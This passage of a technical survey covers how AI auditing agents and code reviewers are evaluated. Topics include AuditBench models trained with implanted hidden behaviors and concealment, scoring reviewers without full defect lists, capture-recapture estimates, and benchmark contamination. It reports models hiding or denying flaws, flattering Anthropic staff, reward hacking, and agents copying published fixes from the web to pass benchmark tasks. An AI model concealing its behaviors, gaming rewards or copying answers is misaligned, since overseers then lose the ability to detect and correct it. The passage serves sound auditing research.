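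They then gave this information to an AI agent, along with five chances to question the models. The agent identified the general subject of the fine-tuning for 91% of the 33 models. An agent that could only chat with the models identified it for 39%, even with 50 questions. The gap is large, although the 33 models contain only 12 different implants, including five sets of false facts and three kinds of bad advice.

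Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no trace of this kind. An investigator that relies on these traces could therefore do very well on implanted flaws and badly on flaws from ordinary training. The experiment does not measure this difference directly, because the chat-trained models had no known flaw to find.

*Model diffing*, which compares a model with an earlier version of itself, also worked on AuditBench's models. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* reports that the implanted changes lie mostly along one direction in the difference between the two versions' weights. A developer looking for a flaw that built up over months of training might have no clean earlier version to compare.

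Implanting can also leave traces in what a model writes. One AuditBench model gives only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and treats everyone else normally. The agent rarely discovered this by chatting with the model. When a tool made the model write the user's messages, it wrote messages from people who said they worked at Anthropic, because its training material contained many such messages. With this tool, the agent found the behavior in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. The training material behind a native flaw might not contain such revealing examples.

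### Making the flaws more realistic

Minder and colleagues think the traces are a form of overfitting. Every training example shares a subject, so the model can reduce its errors by always favoring that subject. Their remedy is to mix unrelated text into the training data. Adding 4,000 ordinary texts to 40,000 documents weakened the traces considerably. With equal amounts of each, none of their agents did more, on average, than identify the general subject.

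Diluting the training data can also weaken the implanted flaw. In one small Llama model, the traces almost disappeared at the lowest ratio, but the model also learned the false facts less well. A tester therefore has to check that the flaw is still there, or an investigator may lose points for missing a behavior the model hardly has. AuditBench's conversation-trained models were trained on equal numbers of demonstrations and ordinary conversations, which may be one reason they were harder to audit, though the researchers did not test this.

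Training a model not to confess removes another shortcut. Before this step, AuditBench's document-trained models admitted their behavior in response to about 51% of test prompts, and the conversation-trained ones in response to about 9%, according to Sheshadri and colleagues. In the first release of the suite, the stronger concealment method cut both rates to about 2% or less. Concealment makes the test harder, but not necessarily more realistic. Many flaws from ordinary training may be easy to see because the model was never trained to hide them, and a test with concealment would understate an investigator's recall for those flaws.

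*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* proposes training test models in a way that could plausibly produce the flaw in practice. For example, a model might become broadly misaligned after learning to cheat for reward during reinforcement learning. If its training resembles that of a model that developed the flaw in practice, its internal activity should be roughly similar too. The tester has less control over the resulting flaw, which may not match any description written in advance. Because no training method has been proven, Sheshadri and colleagues recommend testing tools on models trained in many different ways.

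### Flaws that nobody planted

Auditing agents have also found flaws that nobody planted. Before Claude 4's release, Anthropic's agents found several behaviors in the model, including a drift toward spiritual themes that the company calls a "spiritual bliss" attractor state. In October 2025, Anthropic reported using such agents in a joint exercise with OpenAI to bring out whistleblowing and cheating for reward. Nobody knows how many other unplanted flaws the agents missed.

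In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) used a language model to repeatedly propose and refine guesses about what a reward model wrongly prefers. The method recovered biases that were already known. The same method then found new ones in Skywork-V2-8B, a leading open model, which often favored answers with redundant spacing or invented content.

AuditBench contained a native flaw. Sheshadri and colleagues had an AI model scan 11,060 of the investigator's transcripts for behaviors that they had not planted. In about 20% of the transcripts, the target model finished its answer and then wrote the user's reply as well. Nearly all of these cases came from models with the stronger concealment training. They occurred because an average of 11% of the examples in that training data mistakenly had a user's message in place of the assistant's answer. After the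 researchers corrected the data, retrained the models and repeated the experiments, the share of flagged answers in the worst-affected model fell from 66% to 0.6%, and the remaining cases were false alarms.

This flaw was conspicuous, and the scan found it in transcripts the investigator had already produced. The investigator was scored only on the planted behavior, so it would have received no credit for reporting the flaw. The researchers could not reliably reproduce other oddities that the scan flagged, so they could not add them to the ground truth.

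*Would This Change Your Answer?* (2026) describes it as an open question whether tools that help with planted flaws also help with flaws nobody planted. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues collected unexpected language model behaviors that had not been planted, changed the prompts to see what caused them, and had agents predict the results. Agents with tools that read the model's internal activity did no better than agents that only read the transcript. Predicting what causes a visible behavior is a different task from finding a hidden one, but the result is still a reason not to assume that a tool's gains on planted flaws will carry over to others.

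## Scoring against defects from working systems when the full list is unknown

When a reviewer examines a working program, many of its reports match no listed defect. Nobody has a complete list, so each of these reports may be a false alarm or a new discovery. Suppose a program has 12 recorded defects, and 10 of the reviewer's 100 reports each match a different one. The reviewer's recall on the recorded defects is 83%, but its precision could be anything from 10% to 100%, depending on how many of the other 90 reports are right.

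### Reviewing warnings without a defect list

NIST faced this problem in its first trial of static analyzers, SATE 2008. Nine participants examined open-source programs of 23,000 to 131,000 lines and returned 47,925 warnings. Okun, Gaucher and Black (2009), in *Static Analysis Tool Exposition (SATE) 2008*, report that they planned to compile a master list of the weaknesses in the programs and score every tool against it. They gave up because the warnings were more numerous and harder to judge than they expected, and they had too few people. An analyst spent 4 to 10 minutes on a warning on average, so checking all of them would have taken roughly 3,200 to 8,000 hours. The team analyzed 5,899 warnings, or 12%, and partly automated the work for all but 1,743 of those.

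The choice of warnings to review was a bigger problem than the number reviewed. The analysts concentrated on warnings that the tools rated as severe. Christey (2008), one of the analysts, recalls in *Re*, a message to a security mailing list, that he sometimes picked whatever looked interesting. The share of reviewed warnings that were correct therefore does not estimate any tool's precision. Okun (2010), in *Great SATE reply from Vadim Okun*, conceded that a small sample would have been acceptable if the team had selected it correctly.

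The analysts also settled on a definition of a correct warning only after they had started. Some counted memory errors in administrator-only commands as true defects, while others called such warnings false alarms. NIST later replaced the labels "true" and "false" with "confirmed" and "unconfirmed" to discourage people from calculating error rates.

Even counting defects was difficult. One tool warned four times that Nagios, a network monitoring program, used memory after releasing it. The code released the memory in two places and used it afterwards in two others, which made four paths. The warnings were false, but if they had been right, an analyst could have counted one, two or four defects. Okun and colleagues estimated that only between an eighth and a third of weaknesses can be tied to one or two statements and a single CWE entry. When they rechecked 30 warnings, they found they had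 misjudged 5 and failed to match 13 with other warnings about the same weakness.

For NIST's next trial, reported in *The Second Static Analysis Tool Exposition (SATE) 2009*, Okun, Delaitre and Black (2010) took 30 warnings from each of 17 tool reports and all 11 from a shorter one, for a total of 521 out of 19,287. They chose the 30 at random within each class of warning but took more from the severe classes, so anyone estimating a tool's precision from this sample has to weight each class by its share of the tool's warnings. The analysts could also mark a warning as true but insignificant, or as impossible to decide.

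NIST also hired security experts to look for the most important weaknesses in two of the four programs, which took about a week and a half of working time. The team then searched the tools' reports for related warnings. This gives some evidence about recall, because the experts could find weaknesses that every tool had missed. However, the experts used tools to help them, so their list was not fully independent.

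In May 2010, Okun still called the lack of ground truth a big limitation. He named expert analysis and the use of programs chosen for their publicly recorded vulnerabilities as remedies. *Report on the Third Static Analysis Tool Exposition (SATE 2010)* (Okun, Delaitre and Black, 2011) describes the third trial, which took place in 2010. NIST's later trial on Wireshark relied on publicly recorded vulnerabilities.

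### Vulnerabilities that Airbnb confirmed and fixed

A company can build a similar record from its own repairs. Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri tested AI reviewers on vulnerabilities in Airbnb's code. Outside researchers had reported some of them for a reward, hired security firms had found others, and Airbnb's engineers had found the rest. Each vulnerability had a written description and a recorded repair. It should be present just before the repair and absent just after, so Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri could check an entry by comparing the two versions of the code.

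The reviewer had two tasks. In the first, it examined the code change that had introduced the vulnerability, as it would before developers accepted the change. An AI tool suggested which change this was and one of the researchers checked the suggestion, which left 40 cases. In the second task, which had 49 cases, the reviewer searched the code as it stood just before the repair. The reviewer did not know in either task whether the code contained a vulnerability.

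An AI judge then read the reviewer's reports and the description of the known vulnerability, and decided whether a developer who acted on the reports would have largely removed the vulnerability. The table gives each model's recall, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Reviewer | Reviewing the change (40 cases) | Searching the code (49 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 52.5% (38% to 67%) | 61.2% (47% to 74%) |
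| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.5% (20% to 48%) | 71.4% (58% to 82%) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 17.5% (9% to 32%) | 36.7% (25% to 51%) |

These figures are for reviewers using Airbnb's original instructions. The paper's abstract reports results from after a model had revised those instructions, with 57% for GPT-5.5 on changes and 69% for Sonnet 4.6 on the code search. That model had read descriptions of the missed vulnerabilities, and the researchers tested the revised instructions on the same cases, so the original figures are safer to rely on.

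GPT-5.5 did best on changes and Sonnet 4.6 did best on the code search, but this reversal may be due to chance. Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri calculated p-values for seven comparisons. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if there were no real difference. With seven independent comparisons and no real differences, there is about a 30% chance that at least one p-value falls below the usual threshold of 0.05, so they divided the threshold by seven, to about 0.007. Only GPT-5.5's lead over Opus 4.7 on changes fell below this stricter threshold, with a p-value of 0.001. The gaps between GPT-5.5 and Sonnet 4.6 had p-values of 0.07 on changes and 0.29 on the code search.

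The seven comparisons omit the large difference between Sonnet 4.6, which found 35 vulnerabilities in the code search, and Opus 4.7, which found 18. The same test gives a p-value of about 0.0006 for this difference, which would be significant even if the researchers had added the two missing pairs of models and divided the threshold by nine. The data therefore support two differences between models, both involving Opus 4.7.

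The two tasks differed in their instructions as well as in the amount of code. For changes, the instructions were to report only problems that the change introduced, and to risk missing a theoretical problem rather than raise a false alarm. For the code search, they included worked examples of vulnerabilities common at Airbnb and a list of files to start from, which may have made the search easier. All three models opened files or folders, or ran searches, about twice as often in the code search. On 12 of the 40 changes, Opus 4.7 returned an empty list without opening any file, which an auditor could not tell from the list alone.

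### Why the Airbnb study reports no precision

Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri did not count unmatched reports as false alarms, because Airbnb's records contain only vulnerabilities that somebody had reported and confirmed. One known vulnerability allowed someone to read other people's private messages. Sonnet 4.6 missed it but made eight reports about missing authorization checks in the same service, any of which might be right. In the nine code searches where the judge ruled that Sonnet 4.6 had missed the known vulnerability, the model made an average of five other reports per search.

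The researchers overstate their results when they say the model found several real vulnerabilities in most of these cases. They acknowledge elsewhere that their method does not measure the quality of the additional reports. These reports are specific and plausible, but many false alarms from AI reviewers are too.

The recall figures depend on the judge, which was GPT-5.5 for all three reviewers. It may have been biased toward its own reports, and the researchers did not measure this or check its verdicts against human ones on a large scale. The judge could not decide seven of Sonnet 4.6's 40 cases on changes, compared with one for each of the other models, and undecided cases counted as misses. If all seven had counted as finds, Sonnet 4.6's recall would have been 50%, which would remove nearly all of GPT-5.5's lead.

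A report's wording can also affect the verdict. In one case, both models flagged code that bypassed an authorization check. Sonnet 4.6 described it as an unconventional way to write the code, while GPT-5.5 explained that anyone could trigger a privileged operation on behalf of any user. A developer might well ignore the first report, so it is reasonable to count it as a miss. But bad wording needs a different fix from a failure to notice the problem.

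### Defects that never enter company records

Airbnb's records leave out vulnerabilities that nobody has noticed, which are probably harder to find than the recorded ones. They also leave out defects that developers or automatic checks caught before accepting a change, many of which were probably easy to find. Recall on the records could therefore be higher or lower than recall on all the defects the company's programmers introduce. The records cover only security, so they also omit ordinary errors such as a wrongly calculated price.

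When they built the test, the researchers also dropped vulnerabilities that had no recorded repair or that engineers had fixed outside the application's code. For the first task, they also dropped vulnerabilities caused by several changes together, such as when one change adds faulty code that is switched off and a later change switches it on. These would probably be especially hard for a reviewer who sees one change at a time.

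For the code search, the researchers kept a vulnerability only if an AI judge, given its description, could recognize it in the old version of the code. This removes bad records, but it can also remove vulnerabilities that a language model cannot recognize even with a description.

An auditor of a newly generated design has no such history and would have to borrow records from other projects. Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri warn that the models may rank differently at other companies, which use different programming languages and have different kinds of vulnerability.

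### Rating comments that match no known defect

Testers can also build defect records from public projects. In *CR-Bench*, Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) started with SWE-Bench, a collection of reported problems in Python projects and their repairs. They traced the lines changed by each repair back to the pull requests that introduced them, and kept only cases with exactly one such request. They then used a language model to remove defects that a reviewer could not reasonably have noticed. This left 584 cases, and they ran their tests on a checked subset of 174.

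Each pull request has one known defect. An AI judge sorts the reviewer's comments into hits on that defect, valid suggestions about something else, and noise. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini, each tested with two sets of instructions, found 18% to 33% of the known defects. The researchers report the share of comments that were hits as precision, which was only 3% to 5%.

GPT-5.2, reviewing each pull request once, found 47 of the 174 known defects with a precision of 3.6%. The precision is low mainly because the test has only one known defect per pull request. If each find came from one comment, GPT-5.2 made about 1,300 comments, or seven to eight per request. With that many comments, its precision by this measure would have been about 13% even if it had found every known defect and all its comments had been right.

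Pereira and colleagues therefore also report a *usefulness rate*, the share of comments that are hits or valid suggestions. It ranged from 48% to 84%. A comment about performance or style can count as useful, so the usefulness rate is not the share of comments that report real defects.

*CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026), a second version of the benchmark, dropped precision as a measure and compared nine reviewers using three AI judges. The best reviewers found about a third of the known defects. Gemini Code Assist, a commercial reviewer from Google, found only 8%, though the judges rated 78% of its comments as useful on average. A developer who reads only the comments could easily think that such a reviewer misses few defects.

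The judges disagreed widely about how useful the comments were. The table shows their verdicts on the same set, which GPT-5-mini produced by reviewing each request and then revising its review.

| Judge | Known defects found | Comments rated useful |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 37.4% | 97.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 28.2% | 78.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 35.6% | 41.7% |

The judges agreed more on known defects, probably because they could compare each comment with a written description of the defect. Even so, the choice of judge changed measured recall by 9 percentage points.

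The judge's instructions also had a large effect. GPT-5.4 rated 99% of one GPT-5.2 reviewer's comments as useful under the standard instructions, which told it to call a comment noise only if it was really annoying or unhelpful. It rated only 35% of the same comments as useful under instructions that the researchers meant to be more lenient.

The first *CR-Bench* paper concluded that reviewers have to trade usefulness for recall, but the second paper's results did not support this. In the first, asking GPT-5.2 to look for missed bugs and revise its review raised recall but lowered usefulness from 84% to 66%. In the second, with the same judge model and the same 174 cases, revision again raised recall, but usefulness rose from 82% to 90%. Different instructions to the reviewer or the judge could explain the change. The gain in recall is better supported because it appeared in both versions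 and, in the second, for all four models under all three judges.

The researchers also compared one judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, with three expert developers on 60 comments. The judge agreed with the majority of the developers on 72% of the comments. Pairs of developers agreed with each other on 48% to 75%, so the judge did about as well as another developer would. Most of its errors were hits that it labeled as valid suggestions, which lowers measured recall. All 60 comments came from one reviewer, and the researchers did not check the other two judges in this way.

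### Bounds on precision and expert samples

A tester who can't judge every unmatched report can still give lower and upper bounds for precision. For the reviewer with 100 reports, 10 of which match recorded defects, the bounds are 10% and 100%. If an engineer shows that 25 of the unmatched reports are wrong, for example because the program can never run the lines in question, the upper bound falls to 75%. Each unmatched report that the engineer confirms raises the lower bound by one percentage point.

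Limits like these are often too wide to be useful. For the GPT-5.2 reviewer in the first *CR-Bench* test, they would run from 4% (if only the hits are correct) to 84% (if every comment the judge labeled useful is correct).

Expert review of a random sample narrows the estimate. Suppose engineers draw 30 of the 90 unmatched reports at random and confirm 10. They would then expect about 30 of the 90 to be correct. Adding the 10 matched reports gives about 40 correct reports out of 100, or a precision of 40%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 26% to 58%.

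Some reports will remain undecided, as some did for NIST's analysts. If the engineers can't tell whether 4 of the 20 reports they did not confirm are right, they can calculate precision twice, counting the 4 as wrong and then as right. This gives 40% and 52%, and the tester should report both.

A sample of reports can't show what the reviewer missed, however large it is. For that, the tester needs another source of defects.

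### Pooling reports from several assessors

One such source is a second reviewer. Suppose engineers check every report from reviewers A and B on the same program and confirm 40 real defects from A and 30 from B, with 20 found by both. The combined pool contains 40 + 30 − 20 = 50 different defects. Measured against this pool, A's recall is 80% and B's is 60%. These figures are upper limits, because the pool lacks any defect that both reviewers missed.

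Christey suggested estimating missed defects this way from NIST's data but added that it would not work if the verdicts were unreliable. He also questioned whether a defect counts as missed if the tool was never built to look for that kind. It does for an auditor who relies on an empty list of findings, since the defect is in the design either way, but it is more useful for a toolmaker to separate such defects from those the tool was built to find and didn't.

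A pool is also unfair to reviewers that did not contribute to it. If a third reviewer later finds 15 defects that A and B both missed, it gets no credit until the engineers check its reports and add the defects to the pool.

### Capture-recapture

*Capture-recapture* uses the overlap between two assessors' finds to estimate how many defects both missed. The arithmetic is the same as in error seeding, with one assessor's finds taking the place of the planted faults.

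B found 30 defects, and A found 20 of those, or two thirds. If A is equally good at finding all the other defects, its 40 finds are two thirds of the total, so the total is 60:

estimated total = 40 × 30 / 20 = 60

| | B found it | B missed it |
|---|---|---|
| A found it | 20 | 20 |
| A missed it | 10 | 10 (estimated) |

By this estimate, A's recall is 40/60, or 67%, B's is 50%, and about 10 defects remain that neither reviewer found. The 95% confidence interval for the total is 52 to 78, so between 2 and 28 defects could remain.

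The method assumes that a defect A finds is no more likely than any other to be found by B. This fails when both reviewers find the same easy defects. Suppose a program has 100 defects, of which 50 are easy and 50 are hard, and each reviewer finds 80% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones. Each then finds 45 defects. On average they share 32 easy ones and half a hard one, and the estimate is

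45 × 45 / 32.5 = 62

The estimate is 38 too low. It also puts each reviewer's recall at 72%, when the true figure is 45%.

The size of the error depends on how similar the two assessors are. Let p be A's chance of finding a particular defect and q be B's chance. With many defects, the estimate is close to

true total × (average of p × average of q) / (average of p × q)

In the example, p and q both average 0.45, so the top of the fraction is 0.45 × 0.45 = 0.2025. The average of p × q is (0.64 + 0.01)/2 = 0.325, so the fraction is 0.62. It is below 1 whenever the defects that A finds easily tend to be the ones B finds easily.

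Separate estimates for easy and hard defects would solve the problem in principle. For the easy ones, 40 × 40/32 gives the correct total of 50. But the reviewers find only 5 hard defects each and will usually share one or none. If they share one, the estimate for hard defects is 25, half the true number, and if they share none, there is no estimate.

Assessors with different specialties cause the opposite error, an estimate that is too high. If A mostly finds memory errors and B mostly finds missing authorization checks, they might share only 5 of their 40 and 30 finds, and the estimate would be 240. Failing to recognize that two reports describe the same defect also raises the estimate. If the engineers overlooked 8 of the 20 matches in the first example, it would rise from 60 to 100. Okun and colleagues missed matches for a similar share of the warnings they rechecked. Shared false alarms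 that nobody removes look like defects that both assessors found, so they lower the estimated number of defects that both missed. Five of them in the first example would lower this number from 10 to 20 × 10 / 25 = 8.

With a third assessor, the tester can make a separate estimate from each pair. If the three estimates differ by more than chance would explain, at least one pair is not independent. Similar estimates are weaker evidence of independence, because all three assessors may tend to miss the same defects.

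The Airbnb trial shows that AI reviewers can have such blind spots. Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri found four kinds of vulnerability that GPT-5.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 all consistently missed:

- flaws in business rules, or requests that use up a system's resources
- known flaws in outside libraries
- responses that include data meant only for internal use
- dangerous input that passes through many services before it does harm

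A capture-recapture estimate from these three models would leave out most such vulnerabilities, however many there were. A tester could reduce this problem by pairing an AI reviewer with human reviewers who search the program without seeing the AI's reports. Unless the reviewers work in clearly different ways, it is safer to treat the estimate as a minimum.

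## Audits of contamination in public suites

Anyone can repeat a test on a public suite, but AI developers can also collect its cases and answers from the web as training data. *Contamination* is the presence of a test's cases or answers in an AI reviewer's training data. Suppose a reviewer remembers a share c of the defects in a suite and always reports those, and has a recall of r on the rest. Its measured recall is

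c + (1 − c)r

If r, the reviewer's detection rate on cases it doesn't remember, is 50%, the reviewer scores 55% when it remembers 10% of the cases and 80% when it remembers 60%. A few leaked cases therefore raise the score only slightly, so an auditor needs to know how much of a suite has leaked.

### Four ways to score too high

A public suite can be contaminated when a model learns the test case itself. In *Are Large Language Models Memorizing Bug Benchmarks?*, Ramos, Canelas and colleagues (2024) gave codegen-multi, an older code-writing model, the opening of a repaired file from Defects4J. The model continued with 12 lines identical to the original, including the comments.

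A model can also learn near-copies of a test problem without seeing the test's own version, because many people post solutions to the same programming exercises. *LessLeak-Bench* (Zhou, Weyssow and colleagues, 2025) traced duplicates of APPS, a set of coding problems, to 36 collections of code with "leetcode" in their names, after a popular exercise site.

Sometimes the code or the test's set-up reveals the answer, as Juliet's function names do. In *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*, Le, Shi and Xing (2026) saw AI agents search the web for a bug's issue number and copy the published fix. They also warn that a project's version history may contain the fix.

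Finally, a model may recognize a test and behave differently. A reviewer that receives a 30-line program with no project around it could infer that somebody chose the program for its defect, and might report more than it would in ordinary work. Keeping a suite out of training data does not prevent this or remove clues from the code.

### Searching the training data

If a developer publishes a model's training data, testers can search it for their cases. Zhou and colleagues searched the training data of StarCoder, an open family of models, for cases from 83 software test sets. Their program flagged 6,643 pairs of similar texts, and people confirmed 28% of them as duplicates. On average, 4.8% of the cases in the Python sets had leaked, 2.8% in the Java sets and 0.7% in the C and C++ sets. Leakage varied widely between individual sets. All 40 cases in QuixBugs, a small set of repair tasks, had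 leaked because the training data included a copy of the set. In SWE-bench Verified, 10.6% of the cases had leaked.

The search found only 2 of 483 Defects4J bugs (0.4%), but Ramos and colleagues found 80% of the code repositories behind Defects4J in The Stack, a public collection of code for training language models. Both figures can be right, because a copy of a project may not contain the repaired version of a particular file.

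The search can also miss exact copies. It measures similarity as the number of two-token sequences that two texts share, divided by the number that appear in either, and flags pairs above 70%. If a function with 100 such sequences appears unchanged in a file with 2,000, the similarity is 5%, so a search that compares single functions with whole files would miss it.

To see whether leaks affect results, Zhou and colleagues compared StarCoder-7B's performance on leaked APPS problems and on the others. It solved 4.4% of the leaked problems on the first attempt and 0.9% of the others. This is weak evidence about the size of the effect, because they found only 108 leaked problems, and 4.4% of 108 is fewer than five. The most frequently copied problems may also be easier.

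### Completion and predictability

Most developers keep their training data secret, so testers look for signs of memory in the model's behavior. Ramos and colleagues gave models the text of a file up to some point and checked whether the next five tokens matched the original. They also measured how predictable each file was to the model, using the average negative log-likelihood over its n tokens:

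NLL = −(1/n) Σ log p(token | all earlier tokens)

The table shows this as e^(−NLL), the typical probability the model gave to the correct next token. GitBug-Java contains bugs from 2023, and the new projects date from 2024.

| | Defects4J | GitBug-Java | New Java projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| codegen-multi: five tokens matched | 82% | 55% | 48% |
| codegen-multi: typical probability | 86% | 56% | 43% |
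| Gemma 2 27B: five tokens matched | 64% | 53% | 50% |
| Gemma 2 27B: typical probability | 68% | 57% | 41% |
| Llama 3.1 70B: five tokens matched | 51% | 45% | 41% |
| Llama 3.1 70B: typical probability | 59% | 51% | 36% |

Even on new code, the models matched 41% to 50% of the sequences, because much code is routine. Their higher scores on Defects4J are evidence of memorization. The gap is large for codegen-multi and much smaller for Llama 3.1. The new projects may also use a less familiar style, which would widen the gap without any memorization.

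The faulty and repaired versions of a file usually differ in a few lines, so a model trained only on the faulty version would score almost as well as one trained on the repaired version. A high score therefore does not prove that the model has memorized the repair. A model that has memorized it can also score low, because a different line break counts as a mismatch.

Predictability is also a poor guide to whether a particular case has leaked. Zhou and colleagues ranked equal numbers of leaked and unleaked cases from many test sets by how predictable they were to StarCoder. Usually 40% to 50% of the most predictable cases had leaked, which is no better than picking at random.

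Outsiders usually can't obtain these probabilities for commercial models, but they can ask such a model to complete a case. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, OpenAI reported that Gemini 3 Flash Preview, Claude Opus 4.5 and its own GPT-5.2 could recite some of SWE-bench Verified's original repairs from memory. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) calls the test "increasingly contaminated" and recommends a successor, SWE-bench Pro. Reproducing some repairs proves that the cases leaked, but doesn't show how many points the leak added to each model's score. The Decoder also points out that OpenAI may have a competitive interest in retiring a test that makes its rivals look better.

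A new public test can soon raise the same doubts about contamination. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that the best pass rate on the 731 public tasks of SWE-bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The rise could come from better models, leaked tasks or both.

### Defects newer than the model

A model can't have memorized a defect that nobody had disclosed when its training data ended. If it does much better on older defects than on newer ones, memorization is a possible reason.

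*SEC-bench* (Lee, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared models' performance on 15 vulnerabilities from before the models' cut-off dates and 15 from after. GPT-4o repaired 5 of the older ones and 6 of the newer ones, while Claude 3 Haiku repaired 3 of the older and 2 of the newer. When these results were combined with those from a second task, in which the models had to trigger the vulnerabilities, the difference between older and newer was not significant (p = 0.27). But a comparison this small would usually miss even a fall in success rate from 50% to 25%, so it does not rule out contamination.

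The newer defects may also be harder, because developers have already removed the easy ones from a mature program. A tester can check this with a static analyzer that has not changed in the meantime. Suppose an AI reviewer finds 60% of the older defects and 40% of the newer ones, and the analyzer finds 30% and 20%. Both rates fall by a third, so difficulty alone could explain the drop. If the analyzer had found 30% of each group, contamination would be a more likely explanation.

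Disclosure dates can mislead too. Lee and colleagues dated each vulnerability by when somebody reserved its number in the public register, but people may have discussed the bug or posted a fix earlier.

### Rewriting the code

Another check is to change how the code looks without changing what it does. In *A Metamorphic Testing Approach to Diagnosing Memorization in LLM-Based Program Repair*, De Koning, Asgari and colleagues (2026) renamed functions and variables, turned `for` loops into `while` loops and swapped the two sides of comparisons. They then asked seven models to repair the original and rewritten bugs, ten times each. On Defects4J, every model's success rate fell, from 66% to 62% for GPT-4o and from 35% to 19% for a small Llama 3.1 model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet repaired the original version of one bug in all ten attempts and the rewritten version in none.

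The study exaggerates these drops because it counts, for each model, only bugs that the model repaired at least once in the ten original attempts. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of repairing each bug, whether or not the code has been rewritten. It will repair about 40% of the bugs at least once in ten attempts, and its average success rate on those will be 12.5%. Its success rate on the rewritten versions of the same bugs will be 5%, so the rate appears to fall by 7.5 percentage points even though rewriting made no difference. The weakest model in the study, StarCoder2, had a similar drop of 7.8 points, from 13.9% to 6.1%. The distortion should be smaller for models that repaired most of their bugs reliably. A tester could avoid it by using one set of attempts to choose the bugs and another to measure the original success rate.

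On GitBug-Java, the success rates of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o did not fall, and GPT-4o-mini's fell by 9 points, which was not statistically significant. De Koning and colleagues contrast this with Defects4J, but the three rates are based on 37, 17 and 15 bugs, too few to rule out a drop of 4 or 5 points. The bugs date from January to October 2023, and the models' training data ended in October or November 2023, so the models may have seen these bugs too.

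The results for four open models are better evidence, because the researchers could measure how familiar each model was with each file. Among the more familiar half of the bugs, success after the code was rewritten fell most on the most familiar code, with correlations of 0.17 to 0.40. But for three of the four models, the drop grew again on the least familiar code, so rewriting can confuse a model that has no memory of the original. The check can also miss contamination, because a model may recognize a well-known program under new names.

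*Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation* (2026), a case study of Claude Opus 4.6, shows that misleading names in disguised code can carry over into a model's output even when the model correctly interprets what the code does. The paper also cites research in which disguising code sometimes improved the detection of vulnerabilities. In *A Systematic Study of Code Obfuscation Against LLM-based Vulnerability Detection* (2025), a small Qwen model scored 0.40 on one set of original programs and between 0 and 0.60 on twelve kinds of rewritten ones. Every score for that set is a multiple of 0.2, as it would be with only five programs, so the rise from 0.40 to 0.60 could come from a single program.

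### Juliet without its labels

Researchers still score language models on Juliet. *Strategic Heterogeneous Multi-Agent Architecture for Cost-Effective Code Vulnerability Detection* (2026) uses Juliet's simplest cases, which average 38.5 lines. *VulnLLM-R* (2025) and *SeCodePLT* (2024) describe how to remove the clues from the Java cases. A program deletes the comments and package names, then replaces every name containing "good", "bad" or "cwe" with seven random characters. It does the same to messages the code prints.

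*ROMEO* (2021) checks whether Juliet's programs still contain clues to their labels after translation into assembly language, which removes the comments. One class of weakness in Juliet consists only of suspicious comments, so a detector that still recognizes this class after translation must be using some other clue. *ROMEO* reports no sign of leaked labels, but the test had only 6 flawed and 25 corrected programs of this class, so it could miss a clue that appears in a few files.

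A tester could separate the effect of the names from memorization of the published code by scoring one model on the original cases, on renamed cases, and on cases both renamed and restructured. A lower score on the renamed cases than on the originals would suggest that the model used the names. A further drop on the restructured cases could mean that it had memorized the code, or that the new structure was harder to follow.

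### Checking whether a model recognizes a test

A tester can check for test recognition by showing a model the same code twice, once with a request to find the planted defect and once as part of a routine review. If recall or the false-alarm rate changes, the model is sensitive to the framing. If neither changes, the model may still have recognized the test both times because the code itself looked like an exercise. Putting the defect into a full project makes the test less obvious but also makes the defect harder to find.

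### Duplicates and wrong labels

Researchers who train their own detectors can contaminate a test by splitting a dataset at random, as with the Trust-Hub gates, because copies of the same function may end up in both the training and test sets. PrimeVul, a vulnerability dataset from 2024, addressed this by removing duplicates and testing on code newer than any in the training set.

Wrong labels are a separate problem. Lee and colleagues cite estimates that up to 71% of the samples in existing vulnerability datasets are inaccurate, and that only 51% of the labels in CVEfixes, a widely used collection, are correct. They credit PrimeVul with exposing the poor labels in CVEfixes.

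Wrong labels can make contamination easier to spot. If half of the functions that a dataset lists as faulty are sound, a perfect detector would flag only the other half, so its measured recall would be 50%. A detector that reaches 90% recall with few false alarms on the functions listed as sound has probably learned the labels rather than how to recognize defects.

### What the remedies cost

| Remedy | Main cost | What the tester gives up |
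|---|---|---|
| Private suite | Building it, guarding it and replacing leaked cases | Outside checks and easy comparison with other results |
| New injected faults for each test | About $13 per case in WitnessGym | Native defects |
| Controlled rewriting | Little, once the software exists | Certainty that difficulty is unchanged |
| Defects newer than the model | Continual collection, since each new model needs newer defects | Large samples and a fixed test for comparing models over time |

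Newly injected faults are unpublished, but the program around them may be public. A model that has memorized a popular open-source program could detect a planted change because the code differs from the memorized version. Its measured recall would then overstate its recall when auditing a newly generated design, which no model has seen before. New faults therefore work best in new or private programs.

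Collecting newer defects can be cheap. Lee and colleagues' AI agents reproduced and checked recorded vulnerabilities for an average of $0.87 each. But they succeeded with only 200 of 898 candidates, and vulnerabilities that agents can easily reproduce may not be typical.

### SWE-Test

In *SWE-Test*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026) try to avoid memorized answers by not asking for known defects. They give three other reasons for this design: scoring against a list of known vulnerabilities gives no credit for finding different ones, synthetic bugs are often unlike real ones, and a single verdict does not show where an agent failed.

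The test asks an agent to write an input that makes a real program take a particular branch, which is one outcome of a condition in the code. The tasks come from running a fuzzer on the programs and recording inputs that reached new branches. Each recorded input proves that the task is possible, and the agent never sees it. The test has 60 tasks from 16 C and C++ programs.

The best configuration, Qwen3.8-Max running in Claude Code, solved 55.0% with a tool that reports how close an input came. Seven models running in Claude Code averaged 36.4% with the tool and 19.3% without it. With or without the tool, agents failed more often because they could not satisfy the condition than because they never reached the right function.

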